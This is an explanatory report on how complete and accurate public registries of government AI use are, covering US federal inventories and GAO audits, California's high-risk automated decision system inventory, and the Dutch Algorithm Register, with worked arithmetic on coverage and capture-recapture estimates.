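# How reliable are public inventories and registries of AI use cases

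## What the registries are and how an entry gets into them

An AI registry is a published list of AI systems or their uses, usually with one row (an entry) per use. Some governments call theirs an inventory or a register. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Amsterdam and Helsinki, which launched some of the first city registers in 2020. French cities, Chile, the United Kingdom and Canada have since published their own. A 2024 report for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, counted 69 active public algorithm repositories worldwide.

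Officials, journalists and researchers use these lists for statistics on how many AI uses a government has, how fast the number grows and what share is risky. How far to trust those figures depends a good deal on who wrote the entries and what they stood to gain or lose.

### Who writes an entry, and why

In a government inventory, an agency describes its own AI because rules require it to. Each entry is supposed to cover one use case, meaning one application of AI to one task in one organisation. The agency knows the facts better than any outsider, but it also has reasons to keep the list short. Each entry takes staff time and invites questions, and in the US, an agency that labels a use case "high-impact" takes on safety duties for it.

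An entry in an incident database records an event in which AI did harm or plausibly could have. The organisation that ran the AI normally has no part in writing it. Editors at the AI Incident Database (AIID) work from reports that people submit, mostly news stories. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) uses software to find events in the news. A harm that no reporter noticed will usually be missing from both.

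Commercial catalogues come from companies that sell AI, or from third parties who compile examples of what the technology can do. The typical entry is a customer story. Publishers don't have to list failed projects or remove customers who later dropped the product.

A row in a registry can represent a use, an event or a story. An analyst who divides the incidents in one list by the uses in another, to get something like an accident rate, must first show that both lists cover the same AI. The US federal inventory and the AI Incident Database (AIID), for example, do not cover the same AI.

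### The federal rules

It is easiest to see how an entry gets into a registry in the US federal inventory, because the instructions are public and auditors have examined an agency. In 2020, before agencies had any duty to report, a census found 157 AI uses across 64 of 142 federal agencies. That December, the White House issued *Executive Order 13960* (2020), which required each agency to prepare a yearly list of its non-classified, non-sensitive AI uses, including planned ones, and publish it as far as law and policy allowed. The order excluded defence and national security systems, research and development, and AI inside common commercial products such as word processors.

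Two years later, Congress put the duty into law with the *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022). The Act requires the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets federal reporting rules, to make agencies produce the inventories for five years, so the statutory duty lapses around the start of 2028 unless Congress extends it. The Act exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and it encourages but does not require OMB to set up a single public directory.

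OMB set the details by memorandum, issuing M-24-10 in March 2024 under President Biden. The Federation of American Scientists credits it with widening the inventories' scope, standardising the definitions of AI and adding questions about possible harm. Agencies had only about four months to follow the detailed reporting instructions, which the Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* page dates to 14 August 2024; submissions were due on 16 December. In April 2025, under President Trump, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The new memo kept the expanded inventories and the chief AI officers who maintain them, part of the continuity described in Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

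Das and colleagues count 710 entries in OMB's combined file for 2023, 2,133 for 2024 and 3,611 for 2025. Over the same period, the questionnaire went from 10 fields to 62 and then to 36. What counted as AI also changed. In 2023 agencies had to list every regression model (a statistical formula fitted to past data), however simple, and in 2024 they no longer had to. This comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of Congress.

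### From an office to the public file

At the IRS, an entry starts with a "use case owner", a leader in the business unit that wants the tool. Owners are supposed to submit an entry as soon as managers approve resources for the work, but in practice they take longer. In November 2022 the IRS began work on a system to detect possible insider threats among its computer users, but the system didn't appear in the internal inventory until June 2025. Officials blamed some delays on changing rules about what to list and on the time it took for information to spread through the agency. Other owners don't report a tool because they don't know it uses AI. Officials responsible for a contract with ID.me, a company that verifies taxpayers' identities, told GAO they were unaware that its service used AI.

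A small AI governance team then asks for new entries and has a checklist for reviewing them. In 2025 the team lost over three-quarters of its staff and suspended its quality reviews. It also accepted partial entries, some with only a name, contacts and a business unit, because it considered an incomplete entry better than none. That seems a fair choice for such a short-staffed team, but it lets blanks and mistakes through. GAO found that 62 entries in the June 2025 inventory each had at least one quality issue.

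Because the IRS belongs to the Treasury, its entries go up to the department. M-25-21 makes each agency's chief AI officer responsible for maintaining the inventory, and the agency then sends it to OMB. For the 2025 round the deadline was 22 December 2025, according to OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). When in doubt about whether to report a use, agencies are to "err on the side of inclusion". They must also give each use a life-cycle stage:

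- pre-deployment, for a use still in development or acquisition
- pilot, for a limited test
- deployed
- retired, for a use that was in last year's inventory and has since stopped. It stays on the list for one more round, after which the agency can drop it.

The total includes uses at all four stages. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts retired uses at roughly 9% of the 2025 file and reports that most uses were still in pre-deployment or pilots. The total of 3,611 is therefore far higher than the number of AI uses in operation at the reporting agencies.

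OMB reviews submissions against its required fields, which should catch blank fields but is much less likely to catch a use that nobody entered.

Agencies don't have to write a separate entry for every everyday use of AI. OMB lists twenty common uses, including summarising meetings, drafting documents and generating code, which an agency can certify collectively unless a use is high-impact. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) page accordingly offers one file of individual uses and another of consolidated ones. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that in 2025 more than three-quarters of the largest agencies reported giving a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. Some of the most heavily used AI in government can thus appear only as a ticked item on a separate list, while a small laboratory pilot gets a full entry. The number of entries therefore doesn't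 measure exposure, meaning how much people use a system and so how many occasions for harm there are.

In the last step, agencies had until 28 January 2026 to post a public version on their own websites. They could remove uses whose disclosure would conflict with law or government-wide policy, but OMB expressly rules out embarrassment as a reason. They could also delete the column of use case IDs, the codes that would let a reader follow a use from year to year.

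This step can remove many uses. In December 2024 the IRS had 107 uses in its internal inventory but only 49 in the Treasury's public one, a gap that GAO attributes to permitted exclusions such as sensitive uses and certain research. Leaving out those 58 uses isn't strictly an error, and it doesn't reduce coverage, because coverage is the share of eligible uses that a registry lists and exempt uses aren't eligible. But a reader who took the public figure as the total for the IRS would miss more than half of the uses in its internal inventory.

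OMB then combines the agencies' lists into one file. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop that OMB was "compiling publicly posted AI use case inventory submissions" for release on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data. Agencies continue to edit their own lists after publishing them. The Environmental Protection Agency first released its list on 10 February 2026, and its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) page carries later versions from April and May. OMB also updates the combined file. On 17 December 2024, its *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) held 1,757 uses from 37 agencies. Several agencies had struggled to meet the deadline, and an updated file reached 2,133, FedScoop reported. Any growth rate calculated from 2024 therefore depends on which version is used.

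### What can be wrong with an entry

A registry can fail in six ways, and only some of them show up in the total.

| Error | What is wrong | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A use that belongs in the registry has no entry | Too low |
| False inclusion | The entry does not meet the registry's own definition, for example because the tool is not AI | Too high |
| Duplicate | One use has two or more entries | Too high |
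| Outdated entry | The entry was true once and nobody has corrected it | Too high if the use should have left the list, otherwise none |
| Wrong stage | The entry gives the wrong life-cycle stage, such as "deployed" for a plan | None, but the count of AI in use is off |
| Wrong risk label | The entry puts the use in the wrong risk class | None, but the count of risky uses is off |

One system can involve two of these at once. The Small Business Administration posted its first inventory in March 2026, two months late, and did not include a pilot that aims to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The agency's inspector general considered the pilot high-impact, but managers said it was not, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). If the agency had listed the pilot, its label would probably have been disputed.

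The errors that change the total fit into one line of arithmetic:

**published count = true cases × coverage + false inclusions + duplicates**

An outdated entry that should have been removed counts here as a false inclusion. A registry's published count can be correct even when many of its entries are wrong. Suppose an agency has 1,000 uses that belong in its registry and lists 700 of them (70% coverage), along with 200 tools that are not AI and 100 duplicate rows. The published count is 1,000 × 0.7 + 200 + 100 = 1,000, which matches the true number even though 300 uses are missing and 300 rows should not be there.

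Missing and surplus entries can also distort percentages. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 real uses are high-risk, but the agency lists only half of those, and the surplus rows are all low-risk office tools. The file then shows 100 high-risk uses in 1,000 rows, or 10%, when the true share is 20%. A reader couldn't detect this error from the total, because it still matches the real number of uses.

Suppose that over the next year the agency adopts no new AI but searches its old contracts and finds many of the missing uses. Coverage rises to 90%, the other errors stay the same, and the published count becomes 900 + 200 + 100 = 1,200, which looks like 20% growth.

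A single published number cannot determine four unknowns, so an auditor has to check them separately. This means comparing the registry with an outside record such as contracts to measure coverage, examining a sample of entries to find false inclusions, and matching entries against one another to find duplicates. The number of true cases also depends partly on how a use case is defined. GAO objected to an IRS entry that covered both a tool for translating computer code and a chatbot for asking questions about the code, because the two run independently. IRS officials replied that both serve one "use case scenario" and so make one use case. The second tool has no entry of its own, so it counts as missing in the arithmetic above under GAO's definition but not under the agency's.

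### Good enough for what

A flawed registry can still be useful to a journalist looking for examples, because one true entry can be newsworthy even if many others are missing. In its 2023 inventory, for example, the FBI disclosed that it used Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service that analyses images and can match faces. A missing entry is much harder to interpret. FedScoop notes that no such use appeared in the Justice Department's 2024 inventory. The FBI may have stopped using the service, or it may have renamed the entry, withheld it or left it out by mistake.

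A registry can measure growth accurately without being complete if its errors stay proportionally the same from year to year. If it listed half of all uses every year, with a constant proportion of surplus entries, its totals would be wrong but its growth rate would be right. The errors in the federal inventory have not stayed constant. NASA's list went from 18 uses in 2024 to 425 in 2025, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the jump did not reflect a major change in the agency's actual use. NASA had begun to include research and development uses that it had not reported before.

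## Finding what US federal agencies left out

No amount of reading will turn up an entry that isn't there, and nobody holds a complete list of federal AI to compare the inventory with. Auditors therefore look for AI in records that agencies created for other reasons, then check whether the inventory has an entry for it. They can draw on several kinds of record:

- Contracts show what an agency has bought, but contract documents often describe the result the agency wants and never mention AI.
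- Privacy assessments, which federal law requires for many systems that hold personal data, can describe a system in detail. They are no help with AI that handles no personal data, such as a model that predicts how wildfires spread.
- In interviews, an auditor can ask the people who run a suspected tool whether it uses AI, although they may not know.
- Earlier censuses give a ready-made list, but it ages quickly and may rest on a different definition of AI.

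If a use appears in one of these records but not in the inventory, the auditor has to rule out a legal exemption before calling it an omission. Finding no such use is weak evidence that the inventory is complete, because a use can be missing from all of these records too.

### Agencies that published nothing

Government guidance set March 2022 as the deadline for the first inventories under the 2020 executive order. Lawrence, Cui and Ho, working at Stanford, searched for those inventories in the autumn of 2022. They released their first results that December and reported on the search in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023).

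The researchers started from an official directory of 278 federal agencies and sub-agencies. They removed the ones the order exempted (the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and 19 independent regulators) and a few that no longer existed, which left 220. For each one, they tried the web address that the guidance recommended, a Google search, the agency's own search box and the government's AI.gov site. They aimed to search about as hard as an ordinary member of the public would, so they could have counted an inventory as unpublished when it was just hard to find.

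| Agencies checked | No inventory, counting sub-agencies separately | No inventory, counting parent agencies only |
|---|---|---|
| All 220 | 168 of 220 (76%) | 61 of 78 (78%) |
| Over 400 employees | 78 of 125 (62%) | 21 of 37 (57%) |
| Over 400 employees, with known AI uses | 23 of 49 (47%) | 11 of 23 (48%) |

The 76% figure is a poor measure of omission. Many of the 220 agencies are small and may have had no AI, and the guidance didn't make clear whether such an agency had to post a statement to that effect. To get around this, Lawrence and colleagues went back to the earlier census of 157 AI uses and looked only at agencies with at least one use in it. Nearly half of those had published nothing either. (For the 23 parent agencies, the paper's table has 11 without an inventory, while its text has 11 with one, which would make the failure rate 52% instead of 48%.)

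The census is an imperfect benchmark because it counted only machine learning, a narrower category than the order's definition of AI, and was about three years old by late 2022. It also included uses that agencies had only considered, some of which may never have gone ahead. Still, these limitations are unlikely to fully explain a gap of nearly half.

One agency that did respond, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), stated publicly that it had no relevant AI uses, although the census had found some there.

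Agencies with long inventories also left out systems. Customs and Border Protection, part of the Department of Homeland Security, uses a facial recognition system called the Traveler Verification Service to check people entering and leaving the country. Homeland Security's inventory listed other AI at the border agency but not this system. The agency had already published six privacy impact assessments on its biometric border checks and built a public website about them, so the omission seems more likely to be an oversight or an odd reading of the rules than concealment.

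The Department of Energy listed 45 uses, all from three of its offices. Its fossil energy office was not among them, yet in 2020 that office had advertised "over 60 AI-enabled projects". Some of those projects were probably research that the order exempted. But Lawrence and colleagues noticed that each of the three reporting offices gave a single contact person for all its uses, and they suspect that the other offices had never appointed one. If they are right, uses go missing a whole office at a time, and an auditor who samples a few offices could easily get the total badly wrong.

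After the December 2022 release, eight agencies, including the Treasury and HUD, posted an inventory or an explanation. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) shows that the number of reporting agencies grew from 21 in 2023 to 41 in 2025. Nine of the 41 reported uses for the first time in 2025. Eleven agencies with fewer than 1,000 employees took part that year, up from none in 2023.

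Agencies also became better at publishing their AI paperwork. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) found that by October 2024, 86% of 35 large agencies had published either their plans for complying with OMB's AI rules or a statement that they used no AI. The figure for an earlier set of required AI plans had been 12%. OMB also told agencies to put their inventories at a consistent web address, which makes them much easier to find but doesn't ensure that they are complete.

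### Inventories with blanks

In December 2023 GAO reported on the AI inventories of 23 large civilian agencies. Three, again including HUD, said they had no AI uses. The other 20 submitted 1,241 uses to OMB. GAO compared each inventory with the official instructions and template and found only five agencies gave full information for every use. The other 15 had gaps or inaccuracies, and 13 left out required details such as the responsible office, a contact person or the life-cycle stage.

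GAO checked the entries against a form, so "incomplete" here means that fields were blank. It didn't test whether agencies had listed all their AI, though people sometimes quote the result as evidence that 15 of 20 had failed to. An agency could pass by filling in a very short list correctly. The Department of Education passed with one entry and the Department of Justice with four. Brookings reports that Justice had 170 law enforcement uses in 2025, making up 54% of its inventory, which implies about 315 entries in all. Much of that increase may be due to new adoption or broader reporting rules, but Justice would have passed GAO's test in 2022 even if it had left many uses off its list.

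The agencies blamed staff errors and different readings of the instructions, among other things. GAO recommended that all 15 correct their inventories, but progress was slow. In March 2024 Homeland Security offered its 2023 inventory as evidence that it had made the corrections, but GAO found that gaps remained.

### The IRS audit

GAO's audit of the IRS, which ran from April 2024 to March 2026, examined a single agency in much more depth. The auditors had the internal inventory as well as the public one. They checked entries for blank fields, possible duplicates and inconsistent dates, and compared some of them with technical documents. To look for omissions, they reviewed other IRS records and interviewed the officials responsible for tools that seemed to be missing.

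In June 2025 the IRS's internal inventory held 126 active uses, compared with the 10 that the agency had reported publicly in August 2022. Late entries account for part of that increase. GAO found 43 uses that the IRS had begun before August 2022 but did not enter until 2023 or later. The IRS entered another 27 several months after work on them started, and 11 took a year or more.

The 43 late entries allow a rough estimate of how complete that first public list was. Adding them to the 10 on the list gives at least 53 uses under way at the time. If all 53 were reportable, the list covered about 19% of them. If half of the 43 were exempt, which is close to the exempt share in 2025, coverage was nearer a third. The rules on what to list have changed since, so the IRS may not have had to report some of the 43 in 2022. The calculation also leaves out any tool that the IRS dropped before it was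 listed.

Some tools were still missing from the inventory in June 2025. One was the AI in ID.me's identity checks, including its biometric technology. After GAO raised this in a separate report that month, the IRS started adding two entries for it. The inventory also omitted several contracted tools that the Criminal Investigation unit had for gathering information online to help build criminal cases. The unit's officials said they planned to submit seven more uses. GAO found these tools by following up particular suspicions rather than drawing a random sample, so its findings show that the inventory was incomplete but can't be used to estimate what share of uses it left out.

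GAO traced the omissions partly to poor communication. Under IRS policy, all unclassified AI generally belonged in the internal inventory, but the policy didn't specify that this included contractors' tools and law enforcement tools. The agency-wide requests for new entries didn't mention them either. Officials responsible for missing tools told GAO that they knew about the reporting process but not that it applied to them. Criminal investigators said that OMB's 2024 rules were unclear about commercial products. They also said they might have left out some tools to avoid revealing them to people outside law enforcement. GAO responded that their unit could file a brief, general entry and keep the details in a separate inventory.

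The other main cause was that the IRS procurement office had not reviewed the agency's existing contracts for AI as of May 2025, even though about 80% of the uses in the June 2025 inventory involved contractors in some way. An official told GAO that thousands of contracting documents remained unexamined. Procurement staff doubted that keyword searches would work well, since a contract may not name the technology, but an official who had tried them thought they were feasible. The IRS also had commercial software with an AI feature for searching the full text of contracts. The agency had listed this software in its AI inventory, but the procurement office had no plans to use it to look for other AI.

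The IRS also had no process in May 2025 for spotting AI in new contracts. In an April memo, OMB had told agencies to make vendors disclose their use of AI where appropriate, but the requirement did not take effect until late 2025. GAO made no recommendation on new contracts, both for that reason and because the IRS was still waiting for instructions from the Treasury.

Many of the entries that did exist were incomplete. Of the 62 with at least one fault, some gave no expected benefit (over a quarter of all uses), some lacked a status or life-cycle stage (nearly 10%), and some did not name every business unit involved (at least 10%). Others combined uses that GAO thought should be separate. Such faults can have practical effects. In autumn 2024, the IRS was scheduling its AI reviews by deployment dates that were sometimes wrong, and it risked missing an OMB deadline until GAO pointed this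 out.

GAO attributed these faults to weak quality control and incomplete instructions. The 2025 staff cuts worsened them, because staff need to meet an entry's owner to check it properly. Officials said they could learn enough about a tool from even a partial entry to meet OMB's requirements on time. GAO replied that the IRS could require a few key fields from the start, which would take the team little effort.

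Four of GAO's eight recommendations concern the inventory. They ask the IRS to:

- set up a full quality check for entries
- complete the guidance and the checklist that staff use
- tell staff plainly that contracted tools and sensitive law enforcement tools must be listed
- identify all existing contracts that involve AI and notify the people responsible for them.

The IRS agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations. In February 2026, while reviewing GAO's draft, it published a new policy that covers third-party and law enforcement AI more explicitly.

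### Which absences are lawful

Agencies were required to report only some of the missing uses. The 2020 order exempted the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, and independent regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. The public inventory therefore can't support claims about AI in the US government as a whole. It covers civilian agencies, and even there many uses are exempt.

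In June 2025, 65 of the IRS's 126 active AI uses were excluded from public reporting. The agency had marked 46 as sensitive, 10 as research and nine as both. A sensitive use might, for example, reveal how the IRS selects people for investigation. Research was exempt if it did not yet control or significantly influence decisions about people or organisations, and if the agency had not approved it for operational use.

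Agencies have applied the research exemption unevenly. GAO's 2023 report found that nine of them had listed 277 research uses that they should have left out. State Department officials said they had included theirs because they expected the projects to go into use. One agency may therefore list a research project while another leaves out a very similar one, and an auditor comparing the two lists could mistake the difference for an omission.

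The remaining 61 IRS uses had neither label, so the IRS could have published them. Only 25 appeared in the inventory of individual uses that the Treasury posted in January 2026. Some of the other 36 may have been left out for innocent reasons, because the IRS had retired some tools in the meantime and the Treasury may have certified some common office uses collectively. But IRS officials told GAO that the Treasury had withheld some uses and that use case owners had asked to withhold others. OMB doesn't let an agency withhold a use just because its owner asks. Some of the 36 may well have been omitted improperly, but the published facts don't show how many.

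Even less is known about AI used by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting initiative that President Trump launched in early 2025. Brookings notes that the inventories do not account for AI deployed through it. None of the exclusions above is specific to DOGE, so a DOGE tool running at a civilian agency would presumably have to fall under a general one, such as those for sensitive uses or research, to stay off the list.

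GAO's audit suggests how such tools could be left out of an inventory. The Treasury's chief information officer, who was also the DOGE official for the IRS, described plans that included a new AI tool for modernising old computer code, but he had not contacted the IRS team that keeps the AI inventory about these efforts. GAO did not report that this tool was missing from the inventory, or that DOGE had built it. But a team that learns about AI mainly from the people who use it will have trouble listing a tool if they don't report it.

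### Estimating the uses on neither list

These audits found specific omissions, but none estimated how many uses were missing in total. A method that ecologists use to count fish can sometimes provide such an estimate. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and later catch more. If 60% of the later catch is marked, the first catch probably took about 60% of the fish in the lake.

For AI, suppose that a registry lists 60 uses, and that a researcher who has not looked at it compiles a list of 50 from contracts. Thirty uses are on both lists. The registry thus has 30 of the researcher's 50, or 60%. If it covers other uses equally well, then its 60 entries are 60% of the true total, which must be 100. With n1 and n2 for the sizes of the lists and m for the number of shared uses, the formula is:

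**N = n1 × n2 / m = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100**

Together the lists contain 80 different uses (60 + 50 − 30), so the estimate implies that 20 more are on neither.

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a use more likely to be on the other. That is doubtful for government AI. A large, expensive system tends to have a contract that mentions AI and a manager who knows the reporting rules, while a small AI feature inside a broader service may have neither. For example, the officials in charge of the contract for ID.me's identity checks didn't know that the service used AI. When the same conspicuous systems are more likely to appear on both lists, the overlap m is larger than it would be by chance, and the estimate is too low.

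The error can be large. Suppose that there are really 200 uses, of which 40 are conspicuous and 160 obscure:

| Type of use | True number | In the registry | In the contract list | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 40 | 36 | 30 | 27 |
| Obscure | 160 | 24 | 20 | 3 |
| All | 200 | 60 | 50 | 30 |

The lists have the same sizes and overlap as before, so the formula again gives 100, half the true number. That implies 20 uses are on neither list, when there are really 120.

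An auditor who can tell the two types apart can apply the formula to each separately. For conspicuous uses it gives 36 × 30 / 27 = 40, and for obscure ones 24 × 20 / 3 = 160, both correct. But the larger figure depends on only three matches, so if the auditor overlooked one of them, the estimate for obscure uses would rise from 160 to 240.

Bad matching generally raises the estimate. If the auditor recognised only 20 of the 30 shared uses in the original example, N would be 150. This is a real risk with federal records because names change and many entries lack a persistent identifier, such as a use case ID. The estimate will also be too high if the lists tend to cover different things, for example if a registry covers staff-built tools well and the comparison list has only purchased ones.

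The formula can be roughly tested on the Stanford counts, though for agencies instead of individual uses. Of the 125 large agencies that Lawrence and colleagues checked, 47 had an inventory or appeared in their parent's, 49 had AI in the earlier census, and 26 met both conditions. The formula gives 47 × 49 / 26, or about 89 large agencies with AI. At least one of the two sources shows AI at 70 agencies, so by this estimate roughly 19 more had AI that neither source recorded.

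The true number could be higher, because agencies known for their technical work were likely to appear in both sources. It could also be lower, because the sources are about three years apart. An agency that adopted AI in between could be in the inventories but not in the census, which shrinks the overlap and inflates the estimate. A few agencies, including HUD, also count towards the 47 even though their posted inventories listed no uses.

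## What other governments' registers leave out

In January 2025, California's technology department reported that state agencies were using no high-risk automated systems. In June 2026 it listed six in use, including some that agencies had been running for years. The department described its procedure both times, and the descriptions show how the first inventory ended up listing no systems and which kinds of omission the new procedure could still miss.

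### California's empty inventory

A 2023 California law, Assembly Bill 302, requires the state's Department of Technology to compile a yearly inventory of every "high-risk automated decision system" that state agencies use, develop, buy or propose.

The law defines an automated decision system as software, based on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI, that produces a simple output such as a score or recommendation. The output must assist or replace a person's judgement and materially affect people. A system is high-risk if it assists or replaces decisions that have "a legal or similarly significant effect", including decisions about housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice. The law therefore covers some tools that many people wouldn't call AI, such as a risk score calculated from a criminal record, and leaves out a lot of AI that only helps staff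 with office work. It doesn't apply to the University of California, the legislature or the courts.

The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) describes the first round of reporting. The department emailed instructions to the information officers of 204 agencies, printed the legal definition on the form and sent weekly reminders. It received 198 replies (97%), including from the corrections and employment departments, and none reported a high-risk system.

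Victoria Copeland of UCLA and Stevie Glaberson of Georgetown Law then asked for the underlying data under the state's public records law. They received a single spreadsheet, as they recount in *Why California's AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail* (2026), a commentary for the news site CalMatters. A column headed "Is ADS used" (automated decision system) had "no" for every agency. The heading may just have been shorthand for high-risk systems, but if agencies took it literally, they were denying that they used any automated decision system, which is even harder to believe.

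Public records already contradicted some of those answers. According to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI*, the corrections department had itself reported using software to predict how people would behave after release, including COMPAS, which it had used for at least a decade. The employment department's fraud detection system had paused benefits for 600,000 people between Christmas and New Year in 2020. Some IRS officials had left out a tool because they didn't know it contained AI, but that explanation is much less plausible for COMPAS, since state regulations require the corrections department to use it.

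### What changed in the second round

The California Department of Technology published the results of the second round in June 2026, in its *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory*. It surveyed 182 agencies, down from 204 mostly because the California State University answered as one agency instead of 24. The department received 175 surveys and excused the other seven agencies. Four of those were covered by another agency's answer, one was no longer active and one wasn't a state agency. The last, the State Compensation Insurance Fund, replied that the relevant chapter of the law did not apply to it.

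Four agencies reported eight systems between them:

| System | Agency | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Corrections and Rehabilitation | Scores the needs of people in prison to guide their rehabilitation plans | In use |
| California Static Risk Assessment | Corrections and Rehabilitation | Predicts whether someone will be arrested for a felony within three years of release | In use |
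| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Corrections and Rehabilitation | Recommends responses to parole violations, and whether to end parole | In use |
| Proctorio | California State University | Flags possible cheating in remote exams | In use |
| Turnitin AI writing detection | California State University | Estimates whether a student's work is AI-generated | In use |
| Thomson Reuters UI Fraud Detect | Employment Development Department | Ranks unemployment claims by risk of fraud | In use |
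| Cannabis Product Image Analyzer | Cannabis Control | Checks whether packaging might appeal to children | In development |
| Customised GPT for job applications | California State University | Helped identify applicants who met minimum qualifications | Trial, ended October 2025 |

The entries give much more than a name. The one for the California Static Risk Assessment, for example, explains that people with the top score of 5 cannot join the state's community re-entry programmes and face closer supervision on parole. The corrections department cannot change an automated score, so anyone who disputes one must appeal to the county that supplied the criminal record. The university's entry for Turnitin acknowledges studies in which AI-writing detectors wrongly flagged human writing, especially by non-native English speakers. Other entries are vaguer. The cannabis department reports "very comparable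 results" between its tool and human inspectors but gives no error rate.

The technology department also changed what it did with the answers. It checked each reported system against questions drawn from the law:

- Had the agency switched on the automated features?
- Did the output materially affect a person?
- Which areas of life did it affect?
- Did staff act on a simple output at once, or was the output one part of a longer review?

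The department then met the agencies that had reported systems. Six withdrew their answers, removing seven systems from the list, and the department agreed with every withdrawal. The transport department decided that its two traffic tools informed research and did not affect individuals. The stem cell agency had listed a cybersecurity product, and the California Science Center had listed a video system whose automated features were off. The other withdrawn entries were the finance department's tool for analysing bills, the rehabilitation department's data analysis, and a health agency's funding portal that involved no AI or statistical modelling. The agencies' reasons seem sound in most of these cases.

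According to CalMatters, the department attributed the longer list to evaluating the answers more thoroughly and meeting with agencies. That can't fully explain the increase, because the department met only with agencies that had already answered "yes". The meetings could confirm a system or help an agency withdraw it, but they couldn't reveal a system at an agency that had answered "no". Agencies could also report a system after the survey deadline, but they had to come forward themselves. The increase must therefore have come mainly from what agencies wrote on their forms. Clearer instructions and press coverage of the first report may both have helped, but the published record isn't enough to separate their effects.

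The checks were much better at catching false inclusions than omissions. Agencies initially named about 15 systems, and the review removed nearly half of them. But 165 of the 175 agencies that returned surveys reported no systems, and the department describes no interviews with them. If 3% of those answers were wrong, five more agencies would belong in the inventory, which now has four agencies.

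### What critics say is still missing

Some of the proposed additions to California's list are stronger than others. Copeland and Glaberson name two that seem to fit the law. One is the Uniformity Assessment System, which they say has led to cuts in home care for disabled people. The other is a model that sorts recipients of Medi-Cal, the state's health insurance programme for people on low incomes, by their "risk" and by whether they use too few services. Health care is one of the areas the law names. The state's social services and health care departments both had to answer the survey, but neither is among the agencies that reported a system.

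CalMatters points to several generative AI projects that are also absent. They include pilots to help businesses file taxes and to support staff who work on homelessness, the state university's contract for ChatGPT, and Poppy, an assistant that state employees can use to draft documents and research policy. These are weaker examples of omission because AB 302 covers only high-risk systems, and drafting a memo with Poppy would not normally be a high-risk decision. But if an employee used Poppy to recommend whether someone should receive a benefit, that use might well qualify. A general-purpose assistant is hard to place in an inventory of high-risk systems because its risk depends on what each employee does with it.

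An earlier list of omissions has similar problems. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, responded to the empty first report with seven examples of automation in California's government. Siegel Singh (2026) wrote in *"Going Back to Cali" for AI Governance Lessons* that the state had wrongly declared that it used no algorithmic tools, but the state had claimed only that it used no high-risk ones. Only one of the seven, the employment department's fraud detector, is in the 2026 inventory. The finance department reported its bill analysis tool and then withdrew it. A tool that helps tax staff answer questions probably never belonged in the inventory. The best remaining candidate for an omission is the software that the state's health insurance exchange uses to process documents when checking eligibility.

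The list also includes a chatbot for students applying for financial aid. The California Student Aid Commission, which runs it, is not on the technology department's list of agencies that had to answer the survey, so the survey would have missed the chatbot. The law leaves out most boards, which may be why the commission is not on the department's list.

### The Dutch register

The Netherlands has a national Algorithm Register, but it is largely voluntary. *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), a report by the country's audit body, the Algemene Rekenkamer, compares the register with what 70 government organisations disclosed when auditors asked them directly. The auditors chose the organisations for their effect on citizens and businesses, and all of them replied. They named 433 AI systems that they were using, were testing or had tried in the previous five years. Only 22 of those systems,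 or 5%, were in the register.

Organisations did not have to register all 433, so that 5% is not the register's coverage. Government policy at the time called for the "impactful" ones to be registered by the end of 2025, and EU law was due to require registration of high-risk ones in 2026. Many of the 433 were also experiments or had ended, leaving 120 in use. Even if all 22 registered systems were among those 120, the register would have listed only 18% of the AI in use. The true coverage depends on how many of the 433 were eligible, which the audit did not establish.

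Within months, GroenLinks-PvdA members of the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch upper house, misread the figure, stating in written questions that only 5% of *high-risk* systems were in the register. The audit's figure was for all 433 systems, and organisations had rated only 30 of their current ones as high-risk.

That count of 30 may be too low. The Netherlands Court of Audit concluded that organisations have an incentive to classify systems as low-risk. The EU's AI Act imposes strict requirements on high-risk systems and no further duties on minimal-risk ones. The auditors did not show that any organisation had underrated a system for this reason. They relied on what organisations told them and did not check whether the answers were correct or complete, so the count of 433 could also be too low.

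Purchased software is one likely source of omissions. Of the AI that organisations were using or testing, they had bought 29% from outside suppliers, and one organisation told the auditors that it could realistically acquire AI without knowing it. The problem seems to have persisted. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (October 2026), a report for local officials, described register entries as incomplete and purchased algorithms as a blind spot.

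The register has grown quickly since the audit. It held 1,034 descriptions in July 2025 and 1,450 on 5 June 2026, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). Of the 1,450, organisations had labelled 41 as high-risk AI and 653 as impactful algorithms, and just over half fell into the category "other". The register also accepts algorithms that are not AI, so its total can't be compared directly with the auditors' 433 systems.

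The length of each organisation's list probably reflects how much effort it put into reporting more than how many algorithms it uses. Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions and Utrecht 45. The small municipality of Asten had published 13, while the much larger cities of Maastricht and Zwolle had joined the register and published none. Of the 25 regional public health services, 22 had not joined, although some of their algorithms might appear under a municipality's name.

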